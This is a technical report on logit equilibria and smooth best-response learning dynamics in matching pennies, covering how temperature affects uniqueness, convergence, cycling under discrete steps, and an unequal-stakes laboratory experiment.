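# Logit equilibria and smooth best-response dynamics in matching-pennies-type games: how temperature affects uniqueness

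## Noisy choice, logit equilibrium and learning

In game theory, a logit equilibrium is a steady state among players who usually choose the better of their options but sometimes choose a worse one, and who make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey set out the idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) and fitted it to data from a variety of experiments. It is the best known of the quantal response equilibria, which differ in the kind of noise they assume.

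The temperature T sets how noisy the players' choices are. At a very high temperature they choose almost at random, and near zero they almost always pick the best action. The temperature can also change how many logit equilibria a game has and which one players reach when they learn from repeated play. Matching pennies has one logit equilibrium at every temperature, but a coordination game, in which both players want to do the same thing, has several once the temperature is low enough.

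### Matching pennies and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Matching pennies is one of the smallest interesting examples. Two players, Row and Column, each show a coin at the same time. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

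| | Column shows Heads | Column shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows Heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Row shows Tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Each player has two actions, so the probabilities of showing Heads, p for Row and q for Column, describe their strategies. Row's expected payoff is 2q − 1 from Heads and 1 − 2q from Tails.

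A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure (non-random) strategies, because the loser would gain by showing the other side. Row is willing to randomise only if Heads and Tails give the same expected payoff, which requires Column to play each with equal probability (q = 1/2). Column is likewise willing only if p = 1/2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly.

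Near this equilibrium, a tiny change in Column's behavior reverses Row's best response. If Column shows Heads with probability 0.501, Row's best response is to show Heads every time, although the advantage over Tails is only 0.004 per round. At 0.499, the best response is Tails every time. Real people are unlikely to be that sensitive, so a theory of noisy choice has Row's probability of showing Heads change gradually with the payoff difference.

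### The logit response

Suppose a player has n actions with expected payoffs u₁ to uₙ. The logit response chooses action i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / [exp(u₁/T) + … + exp(uₙ/T)].

With two actions, only the payoff difference d matters, and the logit formula simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). In matching pennies, Row's payoff difference between Heads and Tails is d = 4q − 2. If Column shows Heads with probability q = 0.6, then d = 0.4, and Row shows Heads with probability 0.51 at T = 10, 0.60 at T = 1 and 0.98 at T = 0.1.

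Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain the exponentials in the logit formula by starting from an older rule by the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which people choose each action in proportion to its payoff. That rule fails when payoffs are negative. Its predictions also change if the same constant is added to every payoff, which should not affect anyone's incentives. Exponentials solve both problems because they are always positive and a common constant cancels from the numerator and denominator. There are also two ways to derive the formula from a model of how the player chooses.

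In the first, the player maximises perfectly, but a random shock εᵢ is added to the payoff uᵢ of each action. The player sees the shocks before choosing and takes the action with the largest uᵢ + εᵢ, so the choice looks random to an observer who cannot see them. Let the shocks be independent, each with the Gumbel (or extreme-value) distribution, for which the probability of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−x/T)). The player chooses action i if every other shock εⱼ is smaller than εᵢ + uᵢ − uⱼ. Fix εᵢ = x and write z = exp(−x/T). The probability that this condition holds for a given action j is then exp(−z·exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T)). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other actions and averaging over x gives the integral from zero to infinity of exp(−zS) dz, where S is the sum of exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T) over all actions, including i. That integral equals 1/S, which is the logit formula. The temperature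 T sets the size of the shocks, each of which has a standard deviation of about 1.28 T.

Assuming that the shocks are independent and identically distributed greatly restricts the behaviour the model can fit. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium, in its most general form, can fit any behaviour in any game. Goeree and colleagues reply that this requires unusual shocks. For example, a player might choose between actions worth 1 and 2, where the better action gets no shock and the worse one gets a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The average shock is zero, yet the player picks the worse action 90% of the time. Independent, identically distributed shocks rule this out, because equal payoffs must then lead to equal probabilities and a better action can never be the less likely one. The objection is therefore sound against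 the general theory but does not apply to the logit version.

The second derivation has no shocks. The player picks the probabilities y₁ to yₙ directly, and maximises

y₁u₁ + … + yₙuₙ + T·H(y), where H(y) = −(y₁ ln y₁ + … + yₙ ln yₙ).

H is the entropy of the mixed strategy. It measures how spread out the strategy is, and is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each yᵢ equal to a common constant (the multiplier that keeps the probabilities adding up to one) gives uᵢ − T(ln yᵢ + 1) = constant. So ln yᵢ equals uᵢ/T plus a constant, and yᵢ is proportional to exp(uᵢ/T). The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. T is the weight on entropy, so a player who concentrates on the best action gains expected payoff but loses T for each unit of entropy given up.

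Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that any smooth choice rule based on random payoff shocks can also be derived by maximising expected payoff minus a cost that depends on the choice probabilities. It is therefore no coincidence that both approaches give the logit formula. The converse is false, because with four or more actions, a cost built from the logarithms of the probabilities produces a choice rule that no distribution of shocks can reproduce. They also showed that logit is the only rule either approach can generate among those that give each action a weight depending only on its own payoff and then choose in proportion to the weights.

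### A warning about the parameter

Some papers on this subject use the temperature T, while others use its inverse. Hofbauer and Sandholm divide payoffs by a "noise level" η, which is the same as T. Goeree and colleagues multiply payoffs by a precision λ, which is 1/T, and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, writes β for the same quantity. A high parameter value therefore means near-random choice in Hofbauer and Sandholm's work but near-perfect choice in the other two. In this report, high temperature always means noisy choice.

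The value of T also means little until one knows the payoffs. Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that precision is measured in units of one over payoff. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving T. A temperature of 1 makes choices fairly noisy when the stakes are ±1 but hardly noisy at all when they are ±100.

### Logit equilibrium and why one exists

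So far one player has responded to fixed expected payoffs. In a game those payoffs depend on the other player, who is also choosing noisily. A logit equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies in which each player's strategy is the logit response to the others'. Players make mistakes in it, but they are right about how often everyone else does. For matching pennies the two conditions are

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(4q − 2)/T)) and q = 1/(1 + exp((4p − 2)/T)).

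The signs in the exponents differ because Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. Substituting p = q = 1/2 makes both exponents zero and solves both equations, so the Nash equilibrium of this game is also a logit equilibrium at every temperature. This happens because the stakes are equal. In most games, the logit equilibria move as T changes.

Every game with finitely many players and actions has a logit equilibrium. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point it maps to itself. In matching pennies, the set is the square of all pairs (p, q), and the map sends each pair to the pair of logit responses. The exponential formula is continuous and its values are probabilities, so the map stays inside the square and has a fixed point, which is by definition a logit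 equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same argument for any number of players and adds that every action has strictly positive probability in equilibrium, so at any positive temperature a logit equilibrium can come close to a pure strategy but never reach it.

Brouwer's theorem does not establish whether there is one fixed point or many.

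### Very high and very low temperature

As T → ∞, every exponent uᵢ/T tends to 0, so the probability of each of the n actions tends to 1/n. In matching pennies the payoff difference between the two actions is at most 2, so at T = 100 every logit response lies between 0.495 and 0.505, whatever the opponent does.

High temperature also forces the equilibrium to be unique, because the response map becomes a contraction, meaning that it brings any two profiles closer together. The map leaves every equilibrium fixed, so it cannot bring two different equilibria closer together. Wang works out how much noise this argument needs. A unit change in payoffs can move the probabilities by at most 1/(2T), a maximum reached when two actions share the probability equally. Earlier proofs had used the looser bound 1/T. Uniqueness follows whenever the strength of the feedback from probabilities to payoffs is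 below 2T. This strength is measured by a matrix norm that ignores any change that adds the same amount to every action's payoff. For matching pennies it equals 2, so the argument guarantees uniqueness for T above 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the game has a unique logit equilibrium at every temperature. It accounts only for the strength of the feedback, and in matching pennies the direction also matters.

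McKelvey and Palfrey proved that if a sequence of logit equilibria converges as the temperature T falls to zero, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in the limit one of a player's actions pays δ less than another. Payoffs vary continuously with strategies, so the gap is at least δ/2 far enough along the sequence. The logit formula then makes the better action at least exp(δ/(2T)) times as likely as the worse one, and this ratio grows without bound as T falls. The worse action therefore has probability zero in the limit, so no player puts weight on an inferior action and the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

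### Nash equilibria that no logit equilibrium approaches

The converse of the theorem is false, because some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit equilibria. In a game where every outcome pays everyone zero, every profile is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody can gain by deviating. But the logit response to equal payoffs is an even mix at every temperature, so the profile in which everyone mixes evenly is the only one of the infinitely many Nash equilibria that is a limit of logit equilibria.

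*Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (Kets and Voorneveld, 2007) exactly solves a less trivial case, the three-player minority game, in which each player picks one of two options and prefers to be in the smaller group. If two players choose different options, the third ends up in a group of two either way and is indifferent, so any mix by the third player gives a Nash equilibrium. Kets and Voorneveld show that among equilibria with exactly one mixing player, only those in which that player chooses each option with probability 1/2 are limits of logit equilibria. The pure Nash equilibria and the profile in which all three players mix evenly are also limits.

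A 70–30 mix fails because of how quickly the two committed players' mistakes become rare as T approaches zero. With payoffs scaled as Kets and Voorneveld scale them, one committed player errs with probability of about exp(−0.3/T) and the other with probability of about exp(−0.7/T). The third player's payoff advantage from one option is the difference between these probabilities. For a 70–30 split, the logit formula needs this advantage, divided by T, to stay near 0.85. But the exponentials shrink far faster than T, so the ratio goes to zero and the third player's response goes to 1/2. Nash equilibrium allows indifferent players to mix in any proportion, whereas the logit formula requires a nearly indifferent player's mix to match the payoff difference divided by T.

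### Following the principal branch

McKelvey and Palfrey found a way to select one Nash equilibrium even when several are limits of logit equilibria. At infinite temperature (precision λ = 0), the only logit equilibrium is random play. Lowering the temperature slightly moves the equilibrium slightly, and continuing in this way traces a curve through the space of temperatures and strategies, which they called the principal branch. For generic games, meaning all but an exceptional set of payoffs, the curve leads to a single Nash equilibrium as T goes to zero, which the method selects.

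The other logit equilibria lie on separate curves, whose geometry Bland and Turocy explain. A generic game has an odd number of logit equilibria at almost any temperature. The principal branch runs from random play to a Nash equilibrium. Any other branch that reaches zero temperature must join two Nash equilibria, so it rises from zero, turns round at some positive temperature and returns to zero. Above that temperature, the branch contributes no equilibria.

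The principal branch can also have turning points. Lowering the temperature step by step then fails, because the nearby equilibrium disappears at a turn and a careless calculation jumps to another curve. A reliable calculation follows the curve by arc length, letting T rise temporarily where the curve requires it. Turocy described how to do this in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005), and the game theory package Gambit has a routine that approximates the Nash equilibrium at the end of the principal branch.

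The qualification "generic" matters because there may be no single continuation to follow where branches cross or split, and highly symmetric games are prone to this. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) discusses such cases as a problem for McKelvey and Palfrey's procedure. Numerical work also needs care. For two-player games, *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) continues the branch beyond a precision of 20 and accepts a Nash equilibrium as its limit only after checking that the solutions converge to it.

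Bland and Turocy suggest that the principal branch may be the most relevant one for predicting behaviour, either because it is the only branch or because people are noisy enough that only this branch fits the data. Both reasons are weaker at low temperature in a game with several branches. The construction used to select the equilibrium also does not describe players who start out random and slowly become more precise, and players who learn at a fixed temperature may end up on a different branch.

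### Two models of learning

Smooth best-response dynamics is a differential equation in which each player's strategy moves toward the logit response to the others' current strategies. For matching pennies it reads

dp/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−(4q − 2)/T)) − p

dq/dt = 1/(1 + exp((4p − 2)/T)) − q.

A strategy changes faster the further it is from the logit response. Both strategies stay constant only when p and q equal their logit responses, so the rest points are exactly the logit equilibria. The game and the starting point determine whether play converges to a rest point, and to which one.

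The gradual movement matters. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) analyses symmetric games in which players instead jump all the way to the logit response at every step. It finds that near an isolated mixed equilibrium, once precision is high enough, the jumps overshoot and carry play away from the logit equilibrium.

Smooth fictitious play models people who play the same game repeatedly. It builds on fictitious play, which dates from 1951. In fictitious play, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as the opponent's mixed strategy and plays a best response to it in every round. Hofbauer and Sandholm explain that a small change in beliefs can then flip a player's action completely, so behaviour never settles at a mixed equilibrium even when beliefs do. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps fixed this in 1993 by adding random shocks to payoffs in every round. With Gumbel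 shocks, each player makes a logit response to the opponent's past frequencies. Many papers, including Hofbauer and Sandholm's, call the process stochastic fictitious play.

### From rounds of play to a differential equation

The arithmetic of averages connects the two models, even though one moves smoothly without randomness and the other proceeds in rounds that each produce a definite Heads or Tails.

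Let Pₖ be the share of Heads in Row's first k rounds, and Qₖ the share in Column's. In round k + 1 Row shows either Heads (write h = 1) or Tails (h = 0). The new share is

Pₖ₊₁ = (k·Pₖ + h)/(k + 1) = Pₖ + (h − Pₖ)/(k + 1).

So each round moves the share toward the latest action by a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the distance. Row shows Heads with a probability equal to the logit response to Qₖ; call it R(Qₖ). The average of h, given everything that has happened so far, is therefore R(Qₖ), and the average change in Row's share is

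[R(Qₖ) − Pₖ]/(k + 1).

The bracket is the right-hand side of the differential equation for p, with past shares in place of current strategies. The same steps give the matching result for Column. So on average, one round of smooth fictitious play moves the shares as the differential equation would over a short time of 1/(k + 1).

Suppose that after 10 rounds at T = 1, Row has shown Heads 5 times and Column 6 times. Row's logit response to Column's share of 0.6 is about 0.60, so the next round raises Row's share of Heads by 0.009 on average. The actual change is 0.045 up or down, so random variation outweighs the average change in any single round. This is still true after 1,000 rounds with the same shares, when the average change is about 0.0001 and the actual change is about 0.0005.

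The approximation works because random deviations cancel over many rounds, while the trend accumulates. The random part of the step after round k has a variance of at most 1/(4(k + 1)²), and the variances for all rounds after round k sum to less than 1/(4k). After 10,000 rounds, the total remaining noise therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.005. The sum of the step sizes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit, so the process can always move far enough to follow the differential equation.

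Learning slows down because the steps shrink. The sum of the steps up to round k grows like the natural logarithm of k, so one unit of time in the differential equation corresponds to multiplying the number of rounds by about 2.7. An adjustment that looks quick in the equation can therefore take very many rounds. For example, going from round 100 to round 1,000,000 covers only about nine units of time.

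Because the noise fades but never quite stops, the learners do not always finish where the equation's paths end. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the example of a flow that runs clockwise round a circle and halts at a single point. Every path of the equation ends there, but small random kicks can repeatedly push a learning process past that point and into another lap. Proofs of convergence must rule out such loops. Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) did so in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* for games with two players and two actions each, showing that the frequencies of play converge with probability one as long as the equilibria of the noisy game are countable. When the frequencies converge to a logit equilibrium, behaviour converges too, because the logit response is continuous. Players end up choosing with the equilibrium probabilities in each new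 round, which cannot happen under the original fictitious play in a game like matching pennies.

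## Matching pennies with equal stakes

When each player's payoff is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, matching pennies has one logit equilibrium at every temperature, and players who adjust their strategies gradually converge to it from any starting point. At lower temperatures, they circle the equilibrium more times as they approach it, and if they adjust in steps that are too large, they circle it forever.

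### One crossing at every temperature

It helps to write the two equilibrium conditions with the precision λ = 1/T and to give the two response curves names, R for Row and C for Column:

p = R(q) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(4q − 2)))

q = C(p) = 1/(1 + exp(λ(4p − 2))).

R rises with q and C falls with p, because Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. Substituting q = C(p) into p = R(q) gives p = R(C(p)). As p goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises from 0 to 1. The right side stays strictly between 0 and 1 and falls as p rises, because a higher p lowers C(p), which lowers R. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one value of p.

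Changing the temperature makes the curves steeper or flatter but never turns a rising curve into a falling one. The argument therefore works for every T, including T below 1, where Wang's contraction argument gives no guarantee.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2018), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, extend the result to every two-player, two-action game whose response curves slope in opposite directions. Let rᵢⱼ be Row's payoff when Row plays action i and Column plays action j. Row's advantage from the first action over the second is linear in q, with slope r₁₁ − r₁₂ − r₂₁ + r₂₂, which is 4 in matching pennies. The slope of Column's advantage has the same form and is −4 in matching pennies. If the two slopes have opposite signs, one response curve rises and the other falls, so they cross once.

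The argument also holds when the players have different temperatures, because dividing a player's slope by a positive number does not change its sign. The Nash equilibrium does not have to be mixed, since the argument does not depend on where the curves cross. The argument covers every two-action zero-sum game in which each player's incentives depend on what the other does, because Column's slope is then minus Row's. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* proves uniqueness for zero-sum games of any size.

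### Why the equilibrium stays at one half

Noise usually moves an equilibrium, but not in matching pennies with equal stakes. Players who mix in a Nash equilibrium are indifferent between their actions, and the logit response to indifference is to mix evenly. A Nash equilibrium in which both players mix is therefore also a logit equilibrium only if both mix evenly, as they do here.

The entropy version of the logit response gives the same answer, because entropy peaks at one half. At that point neither payoff nor entropy gives the player a reason to move, however large the weight T. Kianercy and Galstyan give this explanation. Each player's condition holds separately, so the equilibrium stays at one half even if Row is very noisy and Column is almost perfectly rational.

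Experimenters cannot infer the temperature from equilibrium frequencies in this game, because two players who toss coins and two who respond to the smallest payoff difference produce the same frequencies. Kianercy and Galstyan point out that most experiments on learning had used games with a single equilibrium, such as matching pennies, and suggest coordination games as a better way to distinguish learning rules.

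Temperature does change how strongly players react to a departure from the equilibrium. A player's gain is the slope of the logit response, which is the rate at which that player's choice probability changes with the opponent's. For a response with value P, the slope is P(1 − P) times the slope of the payoff advantage, divided by T. At the equilibrium, this is 1/4 × 4λ = λ for Row and −λ for Column. At T = 0.1, if Column's probability of showing Heads rises by one percentage point, Row's rises by about ten.

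### Spiralling in

Let x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2 measure how far the players are from equilibrium. Close to it, one can replace each response curve in the smooth best-response dynamics by its tangent, which gives

dx/dt = −x + λy

dy/dt = −y − λx.

The eigenvalues μ of this system solve (μ + 1)² + λ² = 0, so they are −1 ± iλ. Their real part makes the distance from equilibrium shrink in proportion to exp(−t), while their imaginary part makes play rotate around the equilibrium at λ radians per unit of time.

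Lowering the temperature therefore speeds up the rotation without changing the decay. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−x + λy) + 2y(−y − λx). The two terms with λ cancel, leaving −2(x² + y²), because Row's incentive to match and Column's incentive to mismatch move play at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium. The distance halves about every 0.69 units of time at any temperature. If the players have different temperatures, the decay rate is the same and the speed of rotation is the square root of the product of the two precisions.

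The players' incentives cause the rotation. If both show Heads more than half the time, Row wins more often than Column, so Column shifts to Tails. Row follows, and once both favour Tails, Column shifts back to Heads.

These calculations hold only near the equilibrium, in a region that shrinks as the temperature falls, because the response curves become almost vertical at one half and almost flat elsewhere. But the rate of decay is the same in the extreme case of exact best response. While both players show Heads more than half the time, Row moves toward certain Heads and Column toward certain Tails, so dp/dt = 1 − p and dq/dt = −q. The sum of the two distances from one half is s = p + q − 1, so ds/dt = 1 − p − q = −s. The same calculation works in the other three quarters of the square.

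### Convergence from every starting point

Eigenvalues describe play only near the equilibrium, but an argument about areas shows that play starting further away cannot settle into a loop around it.

The divergence of the dynamics is the derivative of dp/dt with respect to p plus the derivative of dq/dt with respect to q. It gives the rate, per unit of area, at which a small patch of starting points grows or shrinks as the points move. Since dp/dt = R(q) − p and R does not depend on p, the first derivative is −1. The second is −1 for the same reason. The divergence is therefore −2 everywhere, and the area of any patch shrinks in proportion to exp(−2t).

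Suppose some path were a closed loop. Other paths cannot cross it, so the points inside stay inside, and the dynamics carry the enclosed region onto itself. Its area would have to stay constant and shrink at the same time, which is impossible. The same contradiction rules out a loop that leaves the rest point and returns to it.

The last step uses the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem. Under this theorem, a path in the plane that stays in a bounded region must approach a rest point, a closed loop, or a loop made of rest points and the paths that join them. Paths here cannot leave the square of probabilities, because the dynamics point inward on its edges. There are no loops and only one rest point, so every path converges to p = q = 1/2.

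Benaïm and Hirsch use the divergence of −2 for every two-player, two-action game with any smooth noise, since it depends only on neither player responding to their own strategy. Other games of this size may have several equilibria, but their dynamics cannot contain closed loops.

Kianercy and Galstyan reach the same conclusion for Boltzmann Q-learning, in which each player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and makes a logit choice between the estimates. In their formula, the contraction equals the sum of the players' temperatures, so it goes to zero as the temperatures do. This is consistent with the result above because, with equal temperatures, their unit of time is proportional to T, so each unit contains less learning as T falls. When time is measured by the updating of the estimates, the eigenvalues are again −1 ± iλ.

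On either time scale, one full turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by exp(−2πT). At T = 1 this factor is 0.2%, so play hardly appears to rotate. At T = 0.01 it is 94%, and a path takes about eleven turns to halve its distance. In 2006, Tuyls and colleagues reported lasting cycles in this kind of learning. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that they mistook slow convergence for a cycle, which would be easy to do when the distance shrinks so little on each turn.

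### When players adjust in steps

Real players adjust in discrete steps. Suppose in each round both players move their strategies a fraction η of the way to their logit responses, so the new p is p + η(R(q) − p), and likewise for q. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, interpret η as the share of a large population that revises its strategy in a given round. At η = 1, everyone plays the logit response to the previous round.

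Each step now multiplies a small deviation by 1 + η(−1 ± iλ), so the distance from equilibrium changes by the factor

√((1 − η)² + η²λ²).

The equilibrium is locally stable if this factor is below 1. Squaring and cancelling gives the condition

η < 2/(1 + λ²).

In continuous time, the rotation does not change the distance from the equilibrium, because the direction of movement keeps turning. A sideways step of finite length follows a straight line at right angles to the radius, so it increases that distance. Players at lower temperatures take longer sideways steps, and beyond the critical size these steps outweigh the inward pull.

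| Temperature | Time for one turn | Distance left after one turn | Step size η must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 53% | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 94% | 0.0002 |

(The second and third columns refer to continuous adjustment.)

Lowering the temperature therefore slows convergence in discrete rounds, but not in continuous time. The best step size is 1/(1 + λ²), half the critical step size. With it, the distance to equilibrium halves in two rounds at T = 1 and in about 139 rounds at T = 0.1.

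So and Ma prove a condition of the same form for a class of mixed equilibria with any number of players. Play that starts close enough to the smoothed equilibrium converges to it if η is at most ½T²/(T² + W²), where W is a constant that depends on the game. In most games, lowering the temperature also brings the smoothed equilibrium closer to the Nash equilibrium. To bring the error below a small number e, the temperature must be of order e, the step size of order e², and the number of rounds of order 1/e². This matches their overall result that the error after k rounds is of order 1/√k. Matching pennies with equal stakes doesn't have this trade-off, because players at a higher temperature also converge to the Nash equilibrium, and do so faster.

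### The four-step cycle

With full simultaneous replies (η = 1), the condition becomes λ < 1, or T > 1. The behavior at lower temperatures can be worked out exactly. Each round replaces the deviation x with g(y) and the deviation y with −g(x), where g(z) = ½ tanh(2λz) is the logit response measured from one half and has slope λ at zero. Ignoring signs, each round applies g to the deviations and swaps them between the players.

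If λ is at most 1, g always brings a deviation closer to zero, and play converges to one half from every start. If λ exceeds 1, g has a positive fixed point m, which solves m = ½ tanh(2λm), and repeated application of g takes every positive deviation to m. Unless a player starts at exactly one half, play therefore approaches a cycle of four rounds:

- both players favour Heads, and Row usually wins;
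- Row favours Heads and Column Tails, and Column usually wins;
- both favour Tails;
- Row favours Tails and Column Heads.

Then the cycle starts again. Each player chooses the favoured side with a probability of about 76% at T = 0.9 and about 98% at T = 0.5. Over the whole cycle, each player still shows Heads half the time and wins half the time, so the average frequencies alone don't distinguish the cycle from equilibrium.

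*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports the same kind of failure more generally in games with a single mixed equilibrium. When players learn quickly enough, they follow the cycle of best responses and never converge, and in some cases their play is chaotic. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* shows that instability can also occur in a game with a pure Nash equilibrium. In its four-action example, full logit replies become unstable above one critical precision and, for some payoffs, stable again above a second. In matching pennies, they remain unstable at all precisions above the critical value.

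Zhuang, Di and Wu (2018), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, let the players reply in turn, so that Column responds to the mix Row has just adopted. One full round takes p to R(C(p)), whose slope at one half is −λ², so the critical precision is again 1. Above it, the players go through the same four combinations, one move at a time. In other two-action games, the equilibrium is stable under this process if the product of the two gains is less than 1 in absolute value. In a textbook tennis game whose Nash equilibrium has mixes of 0.7 and 0.6, the critical precision is about 3.7 when each player's payoffs are scaled so that the largest is 1.

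Zhuang and colleagues conclude that a logit equilibrium above the critical precision is not a usable prediction, because play would not reach it. They test this on ten constant-sum games from experiments by Erev and colleagues, in which nine fixed pairs played each game 500 times. In five games, the average choices lie near the stable logit equilibria. In three, they lie in the unstable region but closer to the stable equilibria than to the Nash equilibrium. In the remaining two, they are closer to the Nash equilibrium. Zhuang and colleagues therefore count eight games in favour of the stable logit equilibria and two in favour of Nash.

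That count is weak evidence for their process. In three of the eight successes, the data lie where the process should not settle, and averages over 500 rounds cannot show whether the players cycled. More importantly, the critical precision depends on the updating rule, since an equilibrium that is unstable when players move all the way to their logit responses is stable when they adjust slowly.

### Why smooth fictitious play avoids the cycle

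In smooth fictitious play, players respond to the opponent's whole record, and the step size η after k rounds is 1/(k + 1). The step size therefore eventually drops below any critical value, which takes 50 rounds at T = 0.1 and 5,000 at T = 0.01. Near the equilibrium, the average movement is outward until then and inward afterwards. Although the remaining steps keep shrinking, together they are large enough to bring the players to the equilibrium.

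The convergence theorem of Benaïm and Hirsch covers this game at every temperature, and Hofbauer and Sandholm prove the same result for all two-player zero-sum games.

The approach to equilibrium is slow, and low temperature makes it slower, although the frequencies don't show this. Near the equilibrium, the systematic part of the deviation shrinks like 1/k, leaving the random part, which comes from the actual Heads and Tails. A standard calculation for processes with steps of this size gives each player's share of Heads a standard deviation of about 0.5/√k at any temperature, the same as for k tosses of a fair coin.

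But when choosing the next move, each player amplifies the deviation in the opponent's record by the gain λ. After 10,000 rounds, the shares of Heads are typically within half a percentage point of one half. At T = 1, the probability of choosing Heads next is then also within half a point of one half. At T = 0.01, a player whose opponent's record is off by half a point chooses one side with a probability of about 88%. The typical error in the choice probabilities falls to five percentage points after about 100λ² rounds, which is 100 rounds at T = 1 and a million at T = 0.01.

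The protection also depends on players weighting all past rounds equally. If they give more weight to recent rounds, the step size η stops falling. For example, if both players always give the latest round a weight of 2%, η stays at 0.02, and they keep circling the equilibrium at temperatures below about 0.1.

### Other kinds of noise

All these results assume logit noise, but nobody knows exactly what kind of noise affects real players. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, ask which mixed equilibria are stable regardless of the form of noise. They replace entropy with any smooth, strictly concave function of the player's mixed strategy whose slope becomes infinite as an action's probability goes to zero. Each function produces its own smooth response curve and dynamics.

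An isolated equilibrium in which both players mix over all their actions is stable under all smooth best-response dynamics, at arbitrarily low noise, exactly when the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. Such a game can be turned into a zero-sum game by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. The added amounts don't change the player's incentives. Every two-action game with a unique mixed equilibrium belongs to this class. In games of this class, the noisy equilibrium is unique, and play converges to it from every starting point.

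To prove stability, Hofbauer and Hopkins measure how much each player could gain by switching at once to the smooth response, counting both the payoff and the noise term. In matching pennies, the sum of the two potential gains is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. As the players adjust their strategies, each changes what the other could gain, but these two effects cancel because one player's win is the other's loss. The remaining terms come from the curvature of the noise functions and are always negative, so the sum falls to zero. This proof works with any number of actions, whereas the argument about areas needs the strategies to fit into a plane.

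The proof of the converse starts from the eigenvalues, which, as the noise becomes small, are those of a matrix divided by the noise level, minus 1. The matrix has a zero diagonal because no player's incentives depend on their own mix, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. If one has a negative real part, another has a positive real part, which outweighs the −1 once the noise is small enough. Stability therefore requires all the matrix's eigenvalues to have zero real part, which corresponds to pure rotation, as in matching pennies. Hofbauer and Hopkins show that any game outside the class has a pair of deviations in which each player's shift makes the other's more profitable. Some noise functions then make play move away from equilibrium in that direction.

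So and Ma find a related pattern in games with more players. If a game produces pure rotation throughout a neighbourhood of a mixed equilibrium, whatever the shape of the noise, then no nearby joint deviation benefits every player, after removing the parts of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence. The number of players still matters, however, because a three-player version of matching pennies can cycle even in continuous time.

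An equilibrium that is unstable under some kinds of noise can still be stable under logit noise. Ellison and Fudenberg found many games outside the class, with three or more actions per player, whose mixed equilibria are stable under some kinds of noise. The proof of the converse also uses noise functions that random shocks to payoffs could not produce. Hofbauer and Hopkins conjecture that the result holds without them but could not prove it. With two actions per player, a mixed equilibrium that is stable under one kind of noise at low levels is stable under all of them.

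## Matching pennies with unequal stakes, in theory and in the laboratory

When the stakes are unequal, the logit equilibrium of matching pennies differs from the Nash equilibrium, so experiments can distinguish between them. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had students play the game below, with payoffs in US cents and Row's payoff first.

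| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Row plays Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

If the 320 were 80, this would be ordinary matching pennies, with 80 cents for a win and 40 for a loss. Raising that payoff to 320 does not change Row's Nash equilibrium strategy, but 24 of the 25 students in Row's role chose Top. The logit equilibrium also predicts a shift toward Top, though a smaller one.

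### Why Row's own payoff drops out of the Nash equilibrium

Let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. Column expects 80 − 40p from Left and 40 + 40p from Right, and is indifferent when p = 1/2. Row expects 40 + 280q from Top and 80 − 40q from Bottom, and is indifferent when q = 1/8. So in the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight.

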